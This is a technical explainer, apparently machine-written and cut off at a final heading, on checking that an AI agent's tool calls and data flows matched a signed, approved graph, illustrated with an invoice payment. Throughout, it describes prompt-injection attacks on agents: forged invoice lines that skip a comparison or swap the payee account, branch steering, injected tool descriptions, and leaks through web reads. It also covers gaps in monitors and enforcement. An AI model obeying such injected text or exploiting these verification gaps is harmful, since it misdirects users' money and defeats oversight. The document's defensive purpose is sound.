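# Verifying that an AI agent's control and data flows matched the approved graph

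## What the verifier compares, and whom it has to trust

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing calls to outside tools, such as those for reading files, querying databases, sending email or paying bills. Anyone who lets an agent spend money has reason to approve a plan beforehand and to check afterwards that the run followed it. The verifier is the party or program that makes this check, by comparing the approved graph with the trace. The approved graph is a signed description of the permitted steps, the order in which they may run, and the permitted source of each value they use. The trace is the set of signed records that the steps produced when they ran.

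For a small task, comparing the trace with the approved graph is easy. It is harder to know whether to trust the trace, because the same machine that ran the agent may well have written it.

### From a run to two graphs

An agent works in a loop. The program sends the language model the user's request along with descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, that is, the name of a tool and a value for each of its arguments. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and so on until the model returns a final answer instead of a call. Liang, Hu and colleagues, in *SIEVE*, a defence that checks tool calls against a graph, write the history before step t as

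H_t = (q, (a_1, o_1), …, (a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}))

where q is the user's request, a_i a call the agent has already made and o_i the result that came back. A call is itself a pair, a_t = (τ_t, θ_t): a tool and its arguments.

This history contains both flows. The control flow is the sequence of tools, together with the tests that decided between alternatives. The data flow links each argument to its source, which is either the request q or an earlier result o_i. A single run follows one path, but the approved graph has to cover every run that the approver would accept. It therefore contains branches and loops, and for each argument it has a rule, called a binding, that fixes where the value must come from.

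Take a user who asks an agent to pay invoice 2087, for 1,840 euros, if it matches the purchase order. The approved graph has six steps:

| Step | What it does | What may follow | Where its arguments come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | reads the invoice | B | invoice number: the user |
| B | reads the purchase order, up to three attempts | B again after a failed attempt, otherwise C | invoice number: the user |
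| C | compares the totals | D if they match, otherwise F | one total from A, the other from B |
| D | pays | E | amount: the invoice (A); account: the purchase order (B) |
| E | emails the receipt to the user | end | receipt: D; address: the user |
| F | asks the user | end | both totals, from A and B |

Six complete sequences lead through C to an end, counting one, two or three attempts at B. A graph of this size is normal for tasks built on well-defined tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) measured the plans written by CaMeL, a system in which a model that never sees tool results writes the whole plan in advance. For office-type tasks, the plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. The paper's own version, for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, needed 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches, too many for an approver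 to take in at a glance.

### Two attacks on the invoice

Tool outputs go into the same text as the user's request. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness of current agents to this mixing of trusted instructions with untrusted data. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits the mixing by placing text in data the agent reads to change what the agent does. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker aims either to make the agent call a tool the user never asked for or to make it call a legitimate tool with arguments the attacker chose.

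Suppose the invoice ends with a line claiming that the accounts department has already compared it with the order and that payment is overdue. A model that takes the line at face value goes from B straight to D. The amount is still the invoice's and the account is still the purchase order's, so every value has its proper source. Only the path is wrong, because the graph has no edge from B to D. (This doesn't quite fit the scheme of Ma and colleagues. The user did ask for a payment, just not for a payment without a comparison.)

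Now suppose the line is a notice that the supplier has changed banks, with a new account number. The agent runs A, B, C, D and E in order, the totals match, and the receipt goes out. A verifier that checked only the sequence would pass the run. But the data flow is wrong, because D took the account number from the invoice and the binding requires it to come from the purchase order.

*The LLMbda Calculus*, a 2026 paper on information flow in agents, protects control flow by keeping the planning model away from untrusted data. It protects data flow by labelling each value with its provenance and refusing values with the wrong label at sensitive calls. A verifier also needs to check both flows, because each of the two attacks on the invoice gets past one of the checks.

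How much the data-flow check catches depends on how specific the approver's bindings are. Liang and colleagues describe a bill that contains both the real payee's account and an instruction to send an extra "service fee" to an attacker. Both payments use the same tool and take their arguments from the same document, so a rule that only names the document as the source can't distinguish them. The invoice graph would stop the fee in two ways, since it doesn't permit a second D and it requires the account to come from the purchase order. If the approver had bound the account to "the invoice" instead, only the limit on D would stop the fee.

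An attacker can also influence a run without making it leave the approved graph. Foerster and colleagues define control-flow integrity for agents as the property that the planner alone fixes which calls run, in what order and under what conditional logic. They define data-flow security as keeping untrusted data from manipulating the calls' arguments and the values that decide the conditions. In the invoice task, one of the totals that C compares comes from the invoice, so anyone who can edit the invoice can choose the branch. The agent pays if the invoice shows the purchase order's total, and otherwise stops to ask the user. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They demonstrated it on browser agents by planting fake cookie pop-ups in advertising banners, which led the agent down a branch that its own plan contained. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating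 agents, classifies branch steering as distinct from a control-flow violation. That seems right as a definition, but a verifier built on it will pass a steered run, so the approver has to decide whether an outsider's document should have had that much influence over a payment.

### Who has to trust whom

The approver is the person or policy service that authorises the graph, here perhaps the user or the company's finance department. The attester is the system that produces evidence about itself and its run, which here is the server the agent works on. The verifier checks the evidence against the graph, and the relying party acts on the verdict. In the invoice task, the relying party could be a bank that releases the money only after a pass. All these names except "approver" come from *RFC 9334*, a general architecture for remote attestation (the procedure by which one system gives a distant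 one evidence of its state). *RFC 9334* also mentions a bank, one that refuses to transact with a system not known to be in a good state. Older papers call the attester the prover.

The relying party has to trust the verifier completely. The verifier assumes the approved graph is correct, so any mistake the approver made also affects the verdict. Nobody has to trust the language model to follow the graph.

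The attester is the hardest party to trust. Ma and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the model, the software that dispatches its calls or any installed defence, and they draw the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads. That may be a fair assumption for a user who wants protection from a malicious invoice. But a bank that receives a trace from somebody else's server has no grounds for it, because the server's operator controls both the agent and the logs. Three tools reduce how much the bank must trust the operator.

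A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The same input always gives the same digest, and with a secure function nobody can in practice find two inputs that share one. A step record can therefore contain a digest of the invoice instead of the invoice itself, and a verifier with the file can recompute the digest to check whether the agent read that same file. A match shows only that the files are the same, so the invoice could still be forged.

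A signer computes a digital signature from the data and a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly those bytes. If somebody changes 1,840 to 18,400 after signing, the check fails. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed the record, but not that the record is true. It proves very little if the operator has access to the key.

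A trusted execution environment, such as Intel SGX or ARM TrustZone, is an area that the hardware isolates so that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, should be unable to read or change what is inside. With the signing key and the recording code inside, an operator who controls everything else on the server cannot simply write a false record and sign it. According to *SoK*, a survey by Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes of methods for checking how programs execute, designers who rely on this protection assume that an attacker may have compromised anything outside the area, that the hardware works as promised, and that the code inside is minimal and free of vulnerabilities. One flaw in that code can compromise the whole system.

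Hardware of this kind can also sign a digest of the software it loaded, which the verifier can use to identify the program but not to check what it did when it ran. A prompt injection doesn't change the agent's program, so the digest is the same whether the agent compared the totals or skipped the comparison.

### Preventing, proving, delivering

Stopping a forbidden step, proving afterwards which path ran, and making sure the proof arrives are three different services, though a builder can easily expect one mechanism to provide them all. Research on ordinary programs has treated them separately, and the distinction also works well for agents.

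Control-flow integrity is meant to stop the step. Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) proposed it in *Control-Flow Integrity* as a defense against exploits that take over a program's machine code. Their companion paper, *A Theory of Secure Control-Flow* (2005), defines it as requiring execution to follow only paths allowed by a static policy. In practice, a tool computes a graph of the program's legitimate jumps, and checks inside the running program compare each indirect jump with that graph. Ammar and colleagues note that nobody can yet compute a strict graph for complex programs, so many practical tools permit more jumps than the program needs. The graph is easier to produce for an agent, because a person can write down the six steps of the invoice task by hand.

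For an agent, the corresponding device is an enforcement point, a component that every tool call must pass through and that can block the call. If the model calls D and C has not returned a match, the enforcement point blocks the call and the money is not transferred.

The bank learns nothing from this. Even a signed message that no violation occurred would not be enough, because it would not show which of the many permitted paths the run took. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016) made this argument for embedded devices in *C-FLAT*, which introduced control-flow attestation. A run that ended in D and E and a run that ended in F are both free of violations, and a bank holding a payment order wants to know which one occurred. Control-flow attestation gives the remote verifier authenticated evidence of the path. It does not prevent violations on its own, so by the time the verifier sees a trace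 in which D directly follows B, the loss may already have happened. But the verifier can examine behaviour that no local rule forbade, and Ammar and colleagues say such evidence can also expose ordinary logic errors. They add that the evidence is useful only if the verifier can analyse it effectively, a problem that most of the literature has neglected.

Runtime auditing, the remaining service, guarantees that the evidence reaches the verifier even when an attacker controls the attester. Without this guarantee, a compromised server can withhold its trace. Ammar and colleagues observe that attestation without guaranteed delivery is enough where the verifier would not accept a result without the evidence. If the bank holds the 1,840 euros until the trace has passed verification, an operator who withholds the trace gets no payment. If the payment settles at once and the traces follow overnight,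 a thief could hide the theft by withholding the trace. The second arrangement needs guaranteed delivery, or at least a verifier that tracks which traces are due and raises an alarm when one is missing.

### AgentDojo and the attack success rate

Much of the evidence on attacks against agents comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated environments (an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and an online bank), with tools that let the agent read and change their contents. Each test pairs a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. In the bank, one user task is to pay the bill in a text file, and one injection task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account, much as in the invoice 2087 case. The benchmark plants the attacker's text in places such as emails and files, where the agent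 will come across it during the user task.

The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. Version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* (2026) uses, has 949 pairs: 560 in the workspace suite, 144 in banking, 140 in travel and 105 in Slack. The added pairs are all in the workspace suite, which started with 240, so an average over all pairs now gives much more weight to email and calendar tasks and less to payments.

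After each run, ordinary code inspects the state of the environment and decides whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language model as judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge as well. The attack success rate is then a plain average, which Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, write for a given model and suite as

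ASR = (1/N) Σ y_j

with y_j equal to 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's goal in run j and 0 if it did not. Papers usually report it beside utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes, because an agent that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate. A single run can count towards both, if the agent pays the bill and then pays the attacker.

The attack success rate doesn't measure whether a run kept to an approved graph, so it can miss runs that a verifier should reject. If an agent skipped step C and paid a genuine invoice, the run would not count as a successful attack, since no attacker gained anything. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that in some of the benchmark's pairs, the injected tool call executes but the checker records no success because the data the attacker wanted was not yet within the agent's reach.

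Low attack success rates on the benchmark's stock attacks also need careful reading, because the wording of those attacks is fixed. Liang and colleagues report a rate of 0.34% for SIEVE with 87.63% of user tasks completed, a very good result against fixed attacks. CAISI tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, in the workspace suite, and new attacks written for that model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. In a separate test with five injection tasks, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Models have changed since then, but the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks remains. Ma and colleagues had a language model rewrite the injected text, telling it only which attempts had worked. PIGuard, a classifier trained to spot injections, had blocked every stock attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent but let 28.0% of the rewritten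 attacks through. Attacks can also succeed more often on harder tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that a defended model with a 1.9% attack success rate on AgentDojo had a rate more than four times as high on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks. *Bounded Agents* cites a competition with 272,000 attacks on 13 undefended frontier models, in which attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

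Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple defence in which the model picks the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data and loses access to the rest. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%. The defence cannot help when the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases. The invoice task has the same problem because the user and the thief both need the payment tool, so the verifier has to check the order of the calls and the source of the account number.

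An attacker can also put text in a tool's description, which the model reads before it chooses any call. Sakib and colleagues tested 13 models on AgentDojo with identical text placed in either a tool's output or its description. Moving the text from the output to the description raised the attack success rate from 8.8% to 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash but lowered it from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1. A trace that held only the calls and their results would not contain attacker's text placed in a description.

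## Writing an approved graph that can be checked

A verifier can check the order of the calls and the source of the account number only if the approver has specified both unambiguously. "Pay the supplier once the totals match" is clear enough for a person, but a program can't determine from it which document holds the right account or how often the agent may retry a failed read.

### Steps, transitions and bindings

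A graph consists of step templates and the transitions from one to the next. Each template gives the name of a tool and a list of its arguments, and some transitions have a branch condition. A condition must test recorded values, such as whether C returned a match, so that the verifier can repeat the test afterwards. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) allows only eight operators in the conditions of its plan language (equal, less than, contained in and so on) and leaves out "and" and "or". A planner that needs two tests nests one condition inside the other, so every decision has its own place in the plan. Each step also needs a limit on how often it may run.

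Every argument needs a binding as well. Liang and colleagues use three forms:

- Literal(c) fixes the argument to a value c from the user's request. The invoice number is Literal(2087).
- Field(u, k) requires the value that step u returned in its field k. The account in step D is Field(B, account).
- Output(u) requires only that the value depend on the result of step u. It leaves open which part of the result the agent uses and what the agent does with it.

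From the binding, the verifier works out what argument p of step s should have been:

expected(s, p) = c, for Literal(c)

expected(s, p) = result(u)[k], for Field(u, k)

expected(s, p) = undefined, for Output(u)

For the first two forms, the verifier checks whether the expected value equals the one in the trace. For the third, comparing digests is enough if a step passes on a whole result unchanged, but there is no expected value to compare when a model rewrites the result or selects from it. For example, the model writes the text of the receipt email after reading what D returned, and the verifier would have to judge whether the email is a fair account of that result. It could search the result for the figures in the email, but this would reject "EUR 1,840.00" if the result contains 1840, and would accept any figure that occurs in the result, including one that an attacker put there. Liang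 and colleagues therefore leave every Output binding unresolved and hand the call to a language model to judge.

An approver can often replace an Output binding with a Field binding by adding a step. If the invoice is a scanned letter, a model can first extract the total and the date into named fields, which later steps can refer to exactly. The later check is then exact, but the extracted values are no more reliable, because an attacker who wrote the letter can still influence what the model extracts. Girrens and Wang therefore give an extracted value the same low trust as the text it came from.

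The full graph for the invoice task, with tool names filled in, looks like this:

| Step | Tool and bindings | What may follow | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | read_invoice(number = Literal(2087)) | B | 1 |
| B | read_order(invoice = Literal(2087)) | C if the read succeeded; B again if it failed and attempts remain; otherwise end | 3 |
| C | compare(first = Field(A, total), second = Field(B, total)) | D if match = true; F if match = false | 1 |
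| D | pay(amount = Field(A, total), account = Field(B, account)) | E | 1 |
| E | send_email(to = Literal(user's address), body = Output(D)) | end | 1 |
| F | ask_user(invoice_total = Field(A, total), order_total = Field(B, total)) | end | 1 |

Writing the graph out means deciding some things that the informal version left open. After a third failed read, the run ends without a payment. If B ran more than once, Field(B, account) means the account from the successful attempt. The user's address comes from a profile that the program holds before the run starts, so it counts as a literal. The only Output binding is the text of the email. The email can go only to the user, so a wrong text could mislead the user but couldn't move money.

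Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, write the same kind of content as a regular expression, a compact notation for permitted sequences in which a dot means "then" and a plus sign means "or". The runs that reach C become

A · (B + B·B + B·B·B) · C · (D·E + F)

The notation can express "one or more" but has no counter, so the three attempts have to be written out one by one. The same expression also contains the bindings, written as tests that compare an argument with the stored result of an earlier call.

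Software can catch some mistakes before anyone reads the graph. The validator in SPA requires a plan to define each variable before using it. In the invoice graph, that rule would reject a transition from A to D, because D needs an account from a purchase order that the agent would not yet have read. It would allow a transition from B to D, because every value exists by then.

### Deriving the graph from the user's request

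A model can write the graph from the user's request before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written or altered. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction, for example, the agent would then read it too late for it to change the graph.

In CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, the plan is a program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how a privileged model reads the trusted request and writes restricted Python code containing the tool calls, branches and loops. An interpreter runs the code and makes the calls. When a step needs a value from free text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no access to tools and returns structured data. The interpreter stores that data in a variable, with a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a Python policy function checks the call, its arguments and these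 records, then allows or refuses the call. An injection that manipulates the quarantined model can therefore change a variable's value but can't add a step.

Python is convenient for writing plans but makes them awkward to approve. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that CaMeL's Python subset still has dynamic types, control flow through exceptions, and reflection, which make a plan hard to analyse without running it. It recommends a purpose-built language instead. Nikolaou and colleagues translated CaMeL's plans into finite-state machines using only four kinds of code region (tool calls, assignments, conditionals and loops). This is possible because CaMeL's interpreter rejects constructs such as arbitrary while loops. But their translation allows a loop to either continue or end at each round, so the model would not include a limit of three attempts. An approver who wants to check that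 limit would have to state it separately.

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the planning model write a Tool Dependency Graph. Each node is one tool call, and an edge from u to v means v depends on u's response. The planner receives the request, the tool descriptions and trusted background such as the user's profile. If it can supply all of a call's arguments, the node is deterministic. Otherwise, it marks the missing arguments as unknown, with their data types, and the node is pending. The agent then executes the nodes in dependency order, and a model fills in the unknown arguments from earlier results.

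This graph would be too weak for the invoice task. It has no cycles or conditional edges, so it can't express the retries at B or the choice between D and F. A pending argument is also, in effect, an Output binding, so if the payment depends on both the invoice and the purchase order, the graph doesn't stop the model from taking the account from the invoice.

An and colleagues recognise this danger for tasks in which the user and the attacker need the same tool. They tell the model to respond to any instruction in a tool result by making a new call, which they don't run. They return a simulated response instead, so the model treats the instruction as handled and fills in the original arguments as the user intended. With this defence, fewer attacks succeed, but it depends on the model's behaviour and gives a verifier nothing to check.

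The defense still performed well on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o-mini and four standard kinds of attack, the average attack success rate across the four suites fell from 13.16% to 0.69%, and the rate in the banking suite fell from 20.31% to 1.74%. Without attacks, the defended agent completed 67.01% of user tasks according to the text and 69.07% according to the ablation table, compared with 68.04% for the undefended agent. The defense roughly doubled token use. The figures don't measure how well the simulated response would hold up against an attacker who knew about it.

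SPA comes closest to the table above. The planner writes a list of steps, each in one of six forms: retrieve a stored value, call a tool, have a quarantined model process text, show something to the user, branch, or loop over a collection. Arguments may contain only literals, variables and their fields, or lists and objects built from these. Because the language has no arithmetic and no text templates, an approver can see from the plan alone where each value comes from. The planner runs once per request, and if its plan is malformed, the request fails. SPA's interpreter also ends the run at the first tool failure, so the retries at B would have to happen inside the tool.

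Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano and one type of attack. The agent completed 53.0% of user tasks, and 0.4% of the 949 attacks succeeded, all four in the banking suite. They then turned on a check that labels every value with a level of trust and rejects a plan if a value reaches a tool that requires a higher level. No attack succeeded, but task completion fell to 29.0%, and about 53% of runs ended with a rejected plan. The experiment compared only SPA's own configurations, so it isn't clear how many of the failures without the check were due to planning ahead and how many to the small model.

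The label check would probably reject the invoice plan too. If the company rates invoices as untrusted and its payment tool requires trusted input, the amount in D is a violation. The branch is also a violation, because in SPA every step inside a branch inherits the label of the values that decided the branch, and one of those values is a total from the invoice. The approved graph permits both flows because the approver reviewed and accepted them.

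### Recovering a graph from the agent's program

The second source is the agent's own code. In *AGENTFLOW*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads a program's code without running it and produces an Agent Dependency Graph. The nodes are the program's agents and their prompts, models, tools, memory stores and control policies (for instance, a rule that a person must approve every email). One set of edges records which parts belong to which agent, a second records which agent can call which tool or hand over to which other agent, and a third records where information can travel.

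Ordinary program analysis misses most of these links. A developer typically gives an agent its tools by listing them in a constructor, and only the framework turns that list into possible calls. Wang and colleagues wrote rules for 143 such constructs in five frameworks. Their tool finds the constructs, traces each name back to its definition, and then adds the edges within and between agents. Code analysis can't predict what the language model will choose, so the graph contains everything the program permits.

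The tool analysed 59 of 60 sampled projects and found a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per project, while the two existing tools found at most 4 nodes and 2 edges. Wang and colleagues then searched 5,399 open-source projects for paths by which prompt text could reach a sensitive tool's arguments, and found them in 238 projects. They checked 100 of the reports by hand and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but the tool at its end was less dangerous than the rules implied, for example because it could only read from a database. Among 100 agents that had privileged tools but no reports, they found 9 with a risk that the analysis had missed, mostly because the developers had wrapped or attached tools in unusual ways.

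For the invoice agent, a graph of this kind would show one agent with five or six tools, each of which it can call at any time. All results flow into the agent and all arguments flow out of it, so the route from the invoice to the payment looks the same as the route from the purchase order to the payment. This makes the graph no use for approving a single task, but the approver can use it to see the worst the program could do, including whether it can reach the payment tool by a path without an approval rule. The graph could serve as an approved graph only if the developer had fixed the order of the steps in code, as frameworks with explicit workflow graphs allow. *AGENTARMOR* (2025) also applies program analysis to agents, but it builds its graphs from the trace of a run, so they describe what happened and can't serve as the approved graph.

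### Executing the graph or checking a model's proposals

Once the graph exists, a builder has to choose what controls the run. One option is an interpreter that executes the graph itself, as in CaMeL and SPA. SPA's interpreter is deterministic and cannot add, remove or reorder steps. If it works correctly, D cannot run unless C returned a match, and the account can only be the one in the purchase order, because the interpreter copies it from there. The verifier then has much less to examine, and mainly has to establish that this interpreter ran, that it loaded the signed graph, and that nothing else on the server could call the payment tool.

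Using an interpreter still requires some trust in the tools and any quarantined model, because it will pass on a wrong total if a tool returns one. A bug in the interpreter would also affect every run, but a verifier that repeats the checks from the trace might detect it.

The alternative is to let the model propose each call and have an enforcement point compare the proposal with the graph. In Sapien, the engine turns the regular expression into an automaton and tracks every position the run could have reached so far. If none of those positions permits the proposed call, the engine refuses it and tells the agent, which can try something else. Tiffany and colleagues report that success rates across four models were within a few percentage points of an unconstrained agent's. SIEVE works similarly but sends doubtful calls to a model for judgement instead of refusing them.

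This arrangement suits tasks in which the agent has to decide what to read next. It makes more work for the verifier, who must either repeat the comparison for every call, which requires a complete trace with all the values, or establish that the enforcement point ran and that every call went through it. Tiffany and colleagues assume that no call can bypass the enforcement point. For a payment with six steps and structured results, an interpreter seems the better choice, because the model has nothing to decide between the request and the email.

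### How tight to make the bindings

A graph that is too coarse permits attacks, and one that is too fine rejects runs that the approver would have been happy with. One binding in the invoice task can illustrate both problems. In one run, the invoice contains the forged notice about a new bank account. In another, the supplier really has changed banks, and the purchasing department has corrected the order since the approval.

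| Binding for the account in D | Forged notice in the invoice | Genuine change in the purchase order |
|---|---|---|
| Literal(account known at approval) | rejected | rejected |
| Field(B, account) | rejected | accepted |
| Output(A) or Output(B), with a search for the value | accepted | accepted |

In the last row, the attacker's account passes because it occurs in the invoice. The first row is safe against the forged notice but also stops a legitimate payment. It might still be right for a very large sum, where a delay does less harm than a mistake.

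Tiffany and colleagues measured how much the finer rules help by assuming that the attacker had complete control of the agent and checking whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. This is a harsher test than the attack success rate, and it didn't involve running attacks. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as a plain list of permitted tools.

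Experiments with IPIGuard show that a fine-grained graph can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. When An and colleagues held the agent strictly to the planned calls, it completed 51.55% of user tasks. When they also let it add calls that only read information, it completed 69.07%, and the attack success rate rose only from 0.32% to 0.64%. Even with this allowance, the graph can be far too rigid for tasks that require the agent to work out its actions from what it reads. Liang and colleagues tested IPIGuard on AgentLure, a benchmark of such tasks. The attack success rate was 2.81%, the lowest of the defences they compared, but when there were no attacks the agent completed only 42.5% of tasks, while an undefended agent completed all of them.

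Allowing extra reads is a sensible way to loosen a graph, but it is riskier than An and colleagues suggest. They count a visit to an attacker's website as having no real effect, but a request for a web page can carry data in the address, so an agent with the purchase order in its context could leak the supplier's account number through a read. An approver would do better to permit extra reads from named internal sources and keep a binding on any address outside the company.

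Some requests can't have a complete graph before the run. If the user writes "do whatever is on my to-do list", the steps depend on a document that nobody has read yet. In such cases, IPIGuard doesn't add steps that change anything, so it fails some tasks. Sapien leaves part of the policy blank and has a model fill it in once the agent has fetched the list. The plan therefore changes during the run, and the new part needs separate approval.

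### Reviewing a graph that a model wrote

Tiffany and colleagues suggest that language models can now write such policies well enough that people need neither write nor audit them. They argue that an attacker cannot influence the model because it sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. This holds as long as the tool descriptions are trustworthy, but the model can still misunderstand the request. They also note that a vague request produces a broad policy, and that it may be worth having a person confirm high-stakes actions. In their results, 5–7% of attacks remain possible on AgentDojo and 15–38% on Toolathlon, which are high rates if each attack could trigger a payment.

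The reviewer for the invoice should be someone who is responsible for the payment and knows the documents. The user knows which invoice to pay, but may not know, as someone in finance would, that the supplier's verified account is in the purchase order and that the account printed on an invoice shouldn't be relied on. The model that wrote the graph shouldn't approve it, because it would probably repeat any misreading of the request. A reviewer with little time can start with the steps that change something, here D and E, and trace each of their arguments back to its source.

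Software can take over the part of the review that people do badly, which is following every path. Nikolaou and colleagues turn a CaMeL plan into a state machine and use a model checker, a program that tests a logical formula against all possible runs, before the agent calls any tool. A rule for the invoice could be

AG(call_pay ⇒ compare_called)

where AG means "in every state on every path". If the plan contains a path that pays without a comparison, the model checker returns that path as a counterexample. A rule of their own requires that neither the recipient nor the amount of a payment come from an untrusted source:

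AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

If invoices count as untrusted, the graph in the table breaks this rule, because D takes the amount from the invoice. An approver who wants to keep the rule can bind the amount to the purchase order total instead, which equals the invoice amount in every run that reaches D.

A model checker finds only violations of rules that somebody has written. Suppose the planner had swapped the two branches after C, so that the agent paid when the totals differed. With the amount bound to the purchase order, that plan would satisfy both formulas, although a person reading the table would notice the error at once. When a plan fails the check, Nikolaou and colleagues send the counterexample back to the planner, which repairs the plan and tries again until it passes or runs out of attempts. Girrens and Wang don't allow a second attempt, because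 a planner that is told why its plan failed can keep modifying an unsafe plan until it passes. Repair is useful when the planner has left out a step, but a person should read the repaired plan afresh, since it could pass the check and still be wrong.

Reviewers also rely on the names and descriptions of tools. Adam, Lu and colleagues, in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, note that agent applications have to trust third-party documentation to describe tools correctly. A tool called read_order that also sent a copy of each order to its developer would look harmless in the graph. The approver therefore needs separate assurance about the code behind each tool, or at least behind those that handle money or confidential documents.

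Missing rules are the hardest to find by reading. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports 4,745 attacked runs on AgentDojo under a policy about the provenance of values. The benchmark counted 80 attacks as successful, but in most of these the enforcement point had blocked the call or the attack had affected only the agent's written answer. Three were unwanted travel bookings that went through because of a gap in the policy's coverage.

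## Signing the graph and tying the approval to one run

Once the approver has accepted the invoice graph, the program that enforces it and the verifier that checks the run afterwards must both confirm that they have the same graph and that the approver accepted it for this payment. A digital signature can establish both, but it protects only the bytes that the approver signed.

### One graph, one string of bytes

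A hash function works on bytes, and a program can write the same graph as bytes in many ways. Here is part of step D, written twice in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

{"step":"D","limit":1}

{"limit":1,"step":"D"}

Field order has no meaning in JSON, so both lines describe the same limit. But SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives them unrelated digests, so a verifier that receives one line with a signature over the other will reject a run even if it followed the approved graph.

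A canonical encoding prevents this by giving each graph only one written form. RFC 8785, a published scheme for JSON, sorts the fields, removes spaces and standardizes how numbers and special characters are written. It doesn't reorder lists, so if the graph stores its steps in a list, the graph format must also specify their order.

Small departures from the scheme can break it. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2025) requires RFC 8785 for the digest of an agent's configuration, but its sample code uses Python's default JSON function, which puts a space after every comma and colon. The sample code also shortens some field names, such as "config" for "configuration". A developer who follows the text and one who copies the code will therefore get different digests for the same agent, and the server will report the mismatch as a violation of code integrity.

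The opposite fault is more dangerous, because it lets one signature stand for two approvals. Suppose a system signs the arguments of a call followed directly by the number of the policy:

amount=1840, then 21, gives amount=184021

amount=18402, then 1, gives amount=184021

If the fields are joined without a separator, an approver who signs a payment of 1,840 euros under policy 21 has also signed a payment of 18,402 euros under policy 1, because both become "amount=184021". Writing the length before each part prevents this, since "11:amount=1840,2:21" has only one reading. JSON can also be ambiguous when a text contains the field "limit" twice, with the values 1 and 3. Some programs keep the first value and others the last, so the approver's screen could show a limit of one payment while the interpreter allows three.

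A verifier can catch this by decoding the graph, re-encoding it by the canonical rules, and rejecting it if the result differs from the bytes received. The approver's screen should also display the graph decoded from the exact bytes to be signed.

Simplifying the data before hashing can create the same ambiguity. Goswami's sample code strips indentation from prompts, so two prompts that differ only in indentation get the same digest. Those prompts can still mean different things, because indentation can show which rule an exception belongs to.

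### What the approver signs

With a canonical encoding, the approver can sign the graph together with the facts that tie it to one run:

g = H("graph", Encode(graph))

m = Encode(g, policy version, tool digests, model and prompt, task, expiry, one-use number)

σ = Sign(K, H("approval", m))

K is the approver's private key, which the agent must not be able to use, and σ is the signature. The labels "graph" and "approval" stop anyone from presenting one kind of object's digest as another's. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) separates requests, contexts and policies in the same way.

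Each item in m blocks a different misuse:

| Item | Value for the invoice task | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Graph digest | steps A to F | someone attaches the approval to a graph with an edge from B to D |
| Policy version | finance rules, version 12 | the server applies older rules that accepted the account printed on an invoice |
| Tool digests | definitions of the six tools | a different tool takes over the name read_order, or its description changes |
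| Model and prompt | a dated model version and a digest of the system prompt | the operator substitutes a weaker model or a laxer prompt |
| Task instance | user, company and digest of the request | an approval for one company's task serves for another's |
| Expiry | 18:00 today | someone keeps the approval and uses it after the company has cancelled the order |
| One-use number | a random 128-bit number | someone repeats the whole run and pays the supplier twice |

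The task instance is needed even though the graph already contains Literal(2087), because two companies on the same server can each have an invoice 2087. A company that pays hundreds of invoices will also probably approve one graph with a blank for the number, and the signed task instance then has to supply the number.

The intended recipient and the agent's public key are also worth adding, and Goswami's token contains both. Without a named recipient, an approval issued for a test system would also work at the real bank. If the bank asks the agent to prove that it holds the private key matching the public one, a thief who copies the approval can't use it.

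The one-use number only works if the receiver remembers which numbers it has seen. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández write the rule for a number n, a time t and a set N of used numbers as

Fresh(n, t, N) = 1 if n ∉ N and t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max, otherwise 0

They point out that n and t must be part of the proved statement, since otherwise an attacker could attach a fresh number to an old proof. A signature must cover n and t for the same reason.

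The expiry time also keeps N small, because the receiver can delete a number once its approval has lapsed. Two servers with separate sets would each accept the approval once. A single server might also accept it twice if a second request arrives after the server checks the number but before it records it. In a task with several calls, the enforcement point should mark the number as used when the run starts and then apply the limits in the graph. If every call needed an unused number, one approval would cover only step A.

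### Tools that change after approval

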